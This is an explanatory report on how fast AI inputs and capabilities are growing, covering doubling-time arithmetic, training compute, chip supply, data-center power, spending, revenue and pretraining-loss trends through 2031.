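# How Fast AI Is Doubling: Trends in Compute and Capability, and the Milestones to Watch Through 2031

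## What a doubling time says, and what it does over five years

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) use it because several measures, such as computing power, spending and the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for years. A doubling time expresses that growth as one number, which makes trends easy to compare. Forecasting with it is riskier, because an error in the doubling time that hardly matters over one year can make a forecast for the end of 2031 several times too high or too low.

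### Training, running and testing a model

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, programs that use billions of adjustable numbers to produce text and computer code. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes behaviour that earned high grades more likely. This works especially well for mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before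 they answer.

Specialists measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field's growth, estimates that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and that GPT-4, from 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵. Running a finished model also takes computation each time a user asks a question.

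When developers train a series of models with more and more compute, the pretraining loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. Researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. If b were 0.05, each doubling of compute would take away about 3.4% of whatever loss lies above E. The formula concerns the prediction of text, and it leaves open which tasks a model will manage.

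To find that out, researchers give the model a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Epoch AI, which fits a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to a model's results on many benchmarks, explains that a wide range of ability produces about the same benchmark result near 0% and near 100%. Harder tests replace saturated ones, so forecasters can rarely plot ten years of progress with one test.

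### From a yearly growth factor to a doubling time

Suppose a quantity grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has grown by g^t, which equals 2 when t = ln 2 / ln g. In months, the doubling time is therefore

d = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, meaning the most capable ones at a given date, has grown 5× a year since 2020. The formula gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or 5.2 months. *Trends in AI* also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year, doubling every 9 months, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49× a year, doubling every 21 months.

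Growth factors can be combined by multiplying them. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5× a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49× yearly growth in computation per dollar gives about 5.2×, close to the 5× for compute, though the match is loose because the estimates cover different periods. Doubling times don't combine so simply, and they are easy to misjudge. Halving a doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so a quantity that doubles every 9 months grows 2.5-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.5 months grows more than sixfold.

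### How researchers estimate one

On an ordinary graph, exponential growth curves upward. If the vertical axis shows the natural logarithm of the quantity, the same growth makes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. To estimate a doubling time, researchers usually fit a least-squares line to the logarithms over time and divide ln 2 by its slope.

Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which a model's predicted success rate is 50%. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days. To estimate the margin of error, they used a bootstrap, which means they drew a new dataset at random from the original and fitted the line again, 10,000 times. Each time they resampled families of tasks, then tasks, then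 attempts, and 95% of the resulting doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days.

An interval of this kind accounts for sampling error. It doesn't account for a change in the trend or the chance that the tasks represent real work poorly, and Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty about the future to those two things. Some other errors would matter less. If every measured time horizon were ten times too long, the growth rate would be unchanged, and forecast dates would be later by 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at one doubling every 7 months.

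The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, it fitted the trend from three starting points and got doubling times of 196.5 days from 2019, 130.8 days from 2023, and 88.6 days from 2024. Growth may have sped up, in which case the later starts describe the present better. But a later start also leaves fewer models to fit, so each one affects the estimate more. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025, and put little confidence in the faster rate for that reason.

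The doubling time also depends on which models are counted. In the same work that produced the GPT-3 and GPT-4 figures, Epoch AI found that the training compute of all notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, doubling every 3.7 months. Among the ten largest models at any given time, growth after mid-2020 was about 5× a year. Epoch AI attributes the difference to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field, so the faster figure combines catch-up with growth at the frontier.

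Two unusual systems can also change the estimated growth rate. The Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used an extraordinary amount of compute for their day, most of it on simulated games. Compute at the frontier of AI as a whole grew 3.3× a year after about 2018 if they are included, and 4.2× if they are left out. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 390 and the second by about 1,300. The number of models counted as "the frontier" matters much less. Epoch AI tried every number from one to twenty and got similar growth rates.

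### What five years do to a small difference

Over five years, or 60 months, a quantity with a doubling time of d months grows by a factor of 2^(60/d). Because d is in the exponent, a small error in it can greatly change the result.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 21 months | 1.49× | 7× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 98× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 380× |
| 6 months | 4× | 1,000× |
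| 5.2 months | 5× | 3,100× |
| 131 days | 6.9× | 16,000× |
| 88.6 days | 17× | 1.6 million× |

Doubling every 7 months and doubling every 131 days lead to growth that differs by a factor of about two after one year and about 40 after five. METR rounds its 196-day estimate to 7 months, but over five years a 196-day doubling time gives growth of about 630×, while 7 months gives about 380×. The 95% interval around the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days. Over five years, doubling every 107 days gives growth of roughly 137,000×, and doubling every 161 days gives roughly 2,600×.

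Forecasts of when a quantity will reach a given level are less sensitive to the doubling time than forecasts of the level itself. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which is 5.8 years at 7 months each and 3.6 years at 131 days each. The two trends therefore put that increase about two years apart, although their projections for five years from now differ 40-fold.

All this assumes that the growth rate stays put. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and treated each as a random walk with drift: every year the logarithm of the cost moves by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wash out. Suppose the yearly shocks are independent and have variance K², and a forecaster has estimated the drift from m years of change. Then the variance of the forecast's error, τ years ahead and in logarithms,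 is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the accumulation of new shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, and because it grows with the square of the horizon, it becomes the larger term when the record is short. With three years of data, a five-year forecast has ten times the error variance of a one-year forecast. Trends in Farmer and Lafond's data sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless, which is mildly encouraging. Their evidence is about unit costs, though, and whether AI test scores are as predictable is an open question.

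Growth is harder to project when the doubling time keeps changing. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the quantity doubles about eighteen and a half times in five years and grows more than 350,000-fold. If each takes 10% longer, it grows about 90-fold. Such curves are hard to tell apart from early data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR chose not to fit an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential and small changes in the data would enormously change the estimated ceiling.

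### Inputs, test performance and effects

A doubling time can describe what developers put in (chips, electricity, money), how models perform on tests, or what changes in the world as a result. There is no general reason for the three doubling times to be the same.

If a measure of performance rises as compute to the power k, its doubling time is compute's doubling time divided by k. With compute doubling every 5.2 months and k at one half, performance doubles every 10.4 months. Other sources of improvement shorten that time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models, and everything else, including better algorithms, for about a third. The growth rate of computing capacity also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's AI chips gained 2.6× in raw computing capacity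 in a year, but 4.6× in their capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The second measure takes account of memory and communication between chips.

The link between test results and real-world effects is even looser. A main author of the time-horizon method, writing for METR (2026), points out that any task a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, so tests tend to resemble the tasks models were trained on. Doubling the time horizon also does not double the degree of automation, according to the same note. A model that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more work to fix. Some jobs are also not worth handing over until the success rate passes 98%, whereas the headline figure is based on a 50% success rate.

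Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reached a similar view of three benchmarks built from digital office work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are so self-contained that high scores would not mean the automation of whole professions. A trial in November 2026 supports this view, at least for one workplace. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, met the standard it sets for employees.

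But effects need not lag behind. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be nearly all that matters, with scientific discovery, where even a low success rate could be transformative.

Lewis writes mainly about the scores themselves, many of which have no natural doubling time. One score can be meaningfully called twice another only if the scale has a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. The ECI has no true zero either. Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a rise of 15%. Subtracting 100 from every score would put the two models at 30 and 50, a rise of 67%, with no change in the models. Epoch AI therefore reports the index's growth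 in points per year. A percentage score has a true zero but also a ceiling, so a model that gets 60% of the answers right cannot double its score.

Time horizons avoid both difficulties because minutes start at zero and have no upper limit. But a model with twice the horizon may not be twice as capable. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the same models form a straight line when plotted by ECI score and an exponential curve when plotted by time horizon, and in Lewis's view neither scale measures capability itself.

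## Chips, training compute and spending

Companies that train the largest models seldom publish how much compute they used, so the figure of 5× yearly growth in training compute is based largely on outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers make the estimates in its database of models.

### Estimating an unpublished training run

Where possible, they count the arithmetic. If every parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes part in every step, the training compute of a language model is roughly

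C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training, including repeats. For each token, a parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

When N or D is secret, the researchers estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' peak speed and the utilization. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, usually 30% to 50% in large runs. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training iGPT-L, a version of its ImageGPT model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 125 trillion operations a second, so at 30% utilization the run took about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

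If even the hardware is unknown, the researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. They fit curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute they know, then use those curves to find how much compute would produce the new model's scores. This method assumes a link between compute and performance, so Epoch AI advises leaving such estimates out of any study of that link.

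Estimates of training compute have wide margins of error. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 in either direction for the best estimates, 10 for middling ones and 31 for those that Epoch AI labels speculative. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Random errors of this size mostly cancel out when researchers fit a growth rate to many models, but an error that grew over the years would distort the rate. For example, if the figures for the newest models were ten times too high and those for the oldest were right, apparent growth of 5× a year over six years would really have been about 3.4× a year.

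### Growth of 5× a year, and where it came from

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, which corresponds to a doubling time of 4.6 to 6.0 months. The estimate is based on the five largest models at each date, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold. Earlier studies of other sets of models found similar growth. Epoch AI measured about 4× a year for 2010 to 2022, and recommended 4× to 5× when it repeated the analysis in 2024.

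The data are thinnest for the newest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) acknowledged having little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in 2025.

Growth has also been uneven. OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 Transformer article, says this was because reinforcement learning for reasoning had become a cheaper way to improve a model and because OpenAI was short of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that pretraining with 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. That would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027, although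 10²⁷ FLOP is only twice Grok 4's total. The 5× rate is therefore well supported up to early 2025 and less certain since then.

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute, which was about 4.2× a year for leading models of all kinds since 2018. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69× a year, the speed of each chip 1.41× and the length of the run 1.53×. These multiply to only 3.6× because many models lack data on one or more of the three factors. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40% of the growth and longer runs for about a third.

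Runs can't keep getting longer. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start now, or wait and start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve so that each day of computation becomes more valuable at a continuous rate r. A run of length L that ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3× as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35× as much computation. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Anything longer would lose to a rival who started later. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the best length would be under six months.

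Training runs for frontier language models have grown 1.4× longer each year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach the limit on run length around May 2027, but Epoch AI's 90% interval spans August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it. After that, only more chips or faster ones can keep training compute growing at its old rate.

### Chips sold and chips in use

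Researchers add up different kinds of chip by converting them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, measured by the peak number of 8-bit operations it can do per second. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had doubled every 9 months since 2024. In 2023, when the first ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for H100s, it had grown about 6×, doubling in less than 5 months. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, as Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips. More recent data from Epoch AI's *AI chips* show no slowdown at Broadcom, which ships Google's TPU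 chips. The computing power of its shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Quarterly sales add to the world's accumulated stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales reached about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold that year. If 2026 sales were 2.5 times as high, at 33 million, the stock would grow 2.7× to 53 million. If sales kept growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth would eventually settle at the same rate. If sales instead stayed at that 2026 level, the stock would still rise by 33 million a year. Chips also take time to install, so 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

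An older figure, still in circulation, is that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months. Epoch AI presented this as growth of 3.3× a year in total available capacity, but Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the researchers fitted the trend to quarterly sales. The 7-month and 9-month figures therefore both describe growth in sales, not in the total stock. They differ mainly because the older one starts in 2022 and includes the surge of 2023, so the 9-month figure is the better guide to the present.

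Part of the growth comes from getting more performance per dollar. The 1.49× yearly gain is an average. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cheaper computation for chip buyers does not always mean lower prices for renters. Rental prices had usually fallen about 30% a year, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes a rise of about 30% in four months in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rent most of their computing power.

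Prices have not fallen nearly fast enough to hold down the cost of training a frontier model, which rises 3.5× a year and so doubles every 6.6 months. Developers also pay for computation beyond the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

### Data centers

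Training is most efficient when the chips are in one place, so the size of the largest site matters as well as the world total. In August 2024, the largest was a Google site with the capacity of 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity has doubled every seven months since that summer. In November 2026, the largest site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, now part of Musk's company SpaceX, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. The record for electric power has doubled more slowly, every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together, the two rates imply that computation per watt improves about 1.4× a year.

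The record for computing capacity may now grow more slowly too. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the record will have taken nearly 11 months to double.

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of those that will open by the end of 2028 are already under construction. Researchers can track their progress through satellite images and permits, so projections for the next two years are much firmer than those for 2030 or 2031. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that each gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front.

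### Capital spending and revenue

Most of that money comes from a few large cloud companies. Their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, has grown about 70% a year, doubling every 16 months, according to Epoch AI. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put their expected spending on AI in 2026 at nearly $700 billion. At 70% annual growth, that implies roughly $410 billion in 2025 and $240 billion in 2024. Transformer reported that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion in 2025 and Google's parent Alphabet $85 billion. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges*.

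Epoch AI assumed that the whole industry would spend perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, but warned that rapid growth after 2026 was not guaranteed. In June 2026, it calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so the companies can no longer count on paying for it all out of current earnings.

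Revenue at the leading AI developers has grown even faster. OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a full year) rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, or 3.2× a year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025). The pace has hardly changed since. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

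In its stock-market filing, Anthropic reported 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, nearly 12 times the 2024 figure (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*). For 2026, it reported $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third (Understanding AI, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*; Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*). Quarterly growth slowed from 146% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which still implies a doubling time of 5.4 months.

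*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, because some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense. The total grew 3.1× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, and at a yearly rate of 7.5× from January to August 2026. Its doubling time fell from about 7 months to 4, although You and Bye saw signs of slowing within 2026. The total mixes two accounting methods, since Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reported in the fall of 2026 that this difference had led some investors to put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion when it was about $50 billion.

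Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training a frontier model | long-run trend | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
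| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49× | 21 months |
| Largest data center, computing capacity | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Largest data center, power | since mid-2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Capital spending, large cloud companies | recent trend | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computation | since 2023 | 4× | 6 months |
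| OpenAI's revenue | third quarter, 2025 to 2026 | about 3× | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic's revenue | first nine months, 2025 to 2026 | 13× | 3.2 months |
| Anthropic's revenue | latest quarter, annualized | 4.6× | 5.4 months |

### Can training compute outgrow the supply of chips?

It can for a while, because a single training run uses little of the chip supply. The 200,000 chips that Josh You thought a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need are just over 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025.

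The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is growth of roughly 4× a year. If OpenAI uses a constant fraction of its chips for its largest training run, and runs get 1.4× longer each year, its training compute can grow 5.6× a year, which is enough for the observed trend. Once runs stop getting longer, its training compute can grow 4× a year, doubling every six months. Once OpenAI's share of the world's chips also stops rising, its training compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, about 2.5× a year if present sales growth continues.

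How soon that happens depends on how many of the world's AI chips the leading developers already hold. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the working stock at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together hold 20% and grow 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3×, so they would hold about 80% within five years. The stock's growth has since slowed to about 2.6× a year. At that rate they would reach 80% in just over three years, around the start of 2029. Demand from other developers brings the date closer. A company could still use a larger share of its chips for its largest training run, but that would leave fewer for experiments and paying customers.

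If training compute grew 5× in the first year, 4× in each of the next two and 2.5× in each of the last two, it would increase 500-fold over five years, compared with about 3,100-fold if 5× growth lasted throughout. Growth need not stop suddenly. As Epoch AI points out, the stock of chips would keep growing for years even with flat spending, and developers can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

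Higher spending could delay the slowdown, but only briefly. If performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, spending must grow 2.7× a year for computing power to grow 4× a year. Spending that started at $1 trillion, a little under 1% of the world's economic output, would reach about a fifth of today's output after three years of such growth. Epoch AI concludes that growth on this scale is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

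### Power, memory and finance

Electricity could become the limit earlier. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Enlit World reported in April that they used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. AI accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase, and its share is equivalent to about 44 gigawatts of continuous supply.

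The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw just over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 20 with the rest of the servers and the cooling. Reaching the IEA's projected 64 gigawatts would be a 3.2× increase. If computation per watt also improves 1.4× a year for five years, the world's AI computing power would grow about 17-fold by 2030, or 1.8× a year. This calculation is rough, because sites rarely draw their full power and more efficient chips would allow more growth. Still, the IEA's projection is hard to reconcile with the 2.5× annual growth in chips lasting to the end of the decade.

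The industry is planning for more than the IEA projects. One financing platform, set up by Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, is meant to support over 20 gigawatts through 2028, nearly half of the total increase the IEA projects for AI. Many of these plans will probably be delayed. The IEA points to delays in connecting sites to the grid and shortages of power equipment, and planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support. American grids matter most because 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI.

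The IEA also lists memory and chip packaging among the shortages. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, which packaging joins to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of a chip's components in early 2024 to 63%. Newer chips may carry more memory, so this rise alone doesn't prove a shortage. The jump in rental prices is more direct evidence that demand for finished chips has exceeded supply.

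Analysts disagree about whether money will run short before power or chips do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money won't be the limit in the near term, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and investors have since committed nearly that much in loans. About $34.5 billion pays for over a gigawatt of Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease, and $15.2 billion pays for the buildings. Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the chip loans. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and ranks behind the rest for repayment, and lenders accepted 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed part.

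Stock market investors have also been willing to fund AI. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in its November 2026 IPO, after the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

The Information, however, describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. The evidence from Anthropic also has a weakness, because Broadcom and Google, whose guarantees reassured the lenders, sell chips to Anthropic and took part in November's share sale through a private placement. A fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and its guarantors at the same time.

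Anthropic has enough cash to cover its commitments for the coming year. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion in commitments due within 12 months. Its total commitments are $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Understanding AI estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup such sums. Four more quarters of 47% growth would bring it to an annual rate of over $300 billion, while four quarters of 15% growth would bring it to about $120 billion. OpenAI has further to go, having spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A lack of money therefore looks unlikely to stop the sites now under construction,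 but the larger ones planned for the end of the decade depend on revenue the companies do not yet have.

### How far the trend could run by 2030

In November 2026, Epoch AI still judged that the trends in training compute and cost seemed set to continue through 2030, although six months earlier it had written in its newsletter that compute could not keep scaling unless the economy was transformed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) describes scenarios that help explain how both could be right. In the middle scenario, training compute grows 4.6× a year until 2030, after which growth slows for lack of power and chips. The largest training cluster in 2030 costs $200 billion in that scenario, $30 billion if AI disappoints investors, and $1 trillion if they expect widespread automation.

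An industry that spends $1 trillion a year could afford a $200 billion cluster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated to a leading system that would need 9 gigawatts, about a fifth of the increase in AI's power supply that the IEA's projection implies. One developer could perhaps get that much power, but five could not, because their systems would take up the whole increase and leave none for running the models. When Epoch AI added up the power that all the training runs in its scenarios would need in 2030, the totals were unreasonably high in the middle and upper scenarios, so it lowered its investment figures. The largest training run in 2030 could therefore stay close to the old trend even after most frontier developers had fallen behind it.

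## Pretraining loss, algorithmic efficiency and falling prices

A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Pretraining loss reflects both, so it helps show how much models have improved as chips and spending have grown. Companies rarely published their loss figures until November 2026, when OpenAI released a record going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic released its own twelve days later.

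### Calculating the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how to calculate a model's loss. A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The researcher does the same for every token in a text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. This average is the model's loss on that text, also called log-perplexity.

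Suppose a model gives each correct next token a probability of one half. Its log-perplexity is −ln(1/2), or 0.693. Its perplexity is e^0.693 = 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. If a model gives half of the correct tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average probability is still one half, but the log-perplexity rises to (0.105 + 2.303)/2, or 1.204.

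Loss has no simple doubling or halving time because it falls toward a floor above zero. Even a perfect predictor couldn't know which of several equally good names a programmer will pick for a variable. In the scaling law L = E + a × C^(−b), the floor is E, and only the part of the loss above E can keep halving. Nobody knows what E is for OpenAI's test data.

The same drop in loss can therefore represent very different amounts of progress. Suppose the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 and b is 0.05. If the floor, E, is zero, that takes 37 times as much compute. If E is 0.6, it takes about 560,000 times as much, because the part of the loss above the floor has to fall by almost half. Researchers would estimate b and E together, so the real uncertainty is smaller than this range, but still large. OpenAI expects that as models approach the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger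 gains in intelligence.

### OpenAI's record

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Base models have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training. OpenAI tested them on a set of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91.

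Two other sources give some of the values in between. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Microsoft's result for its MAI-2 Base model, which Microsoft tested on the same code with OpenAI's permission. The last column of the table is e^(−loss), the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

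| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. This is an extrapolation from recent models, which gained new abilities as the loss fell. According to the post, nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi also doubts how much of the improvement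 in mathematics came from the lower loss, because much else about the models was improving at the same time.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots OpenAI's figures by release date and fits a line with one bend, in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, which the company had not released.

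Scaling laws predict a gradual slowdown. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last, by about 8% if compute grows 5× a year and b is 0.05. Steady growth in compute therefore can't explain the bend.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. But it reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

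A pseudonymous critic of METR's analysis, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it had a new model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could apply all that research together and use the computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

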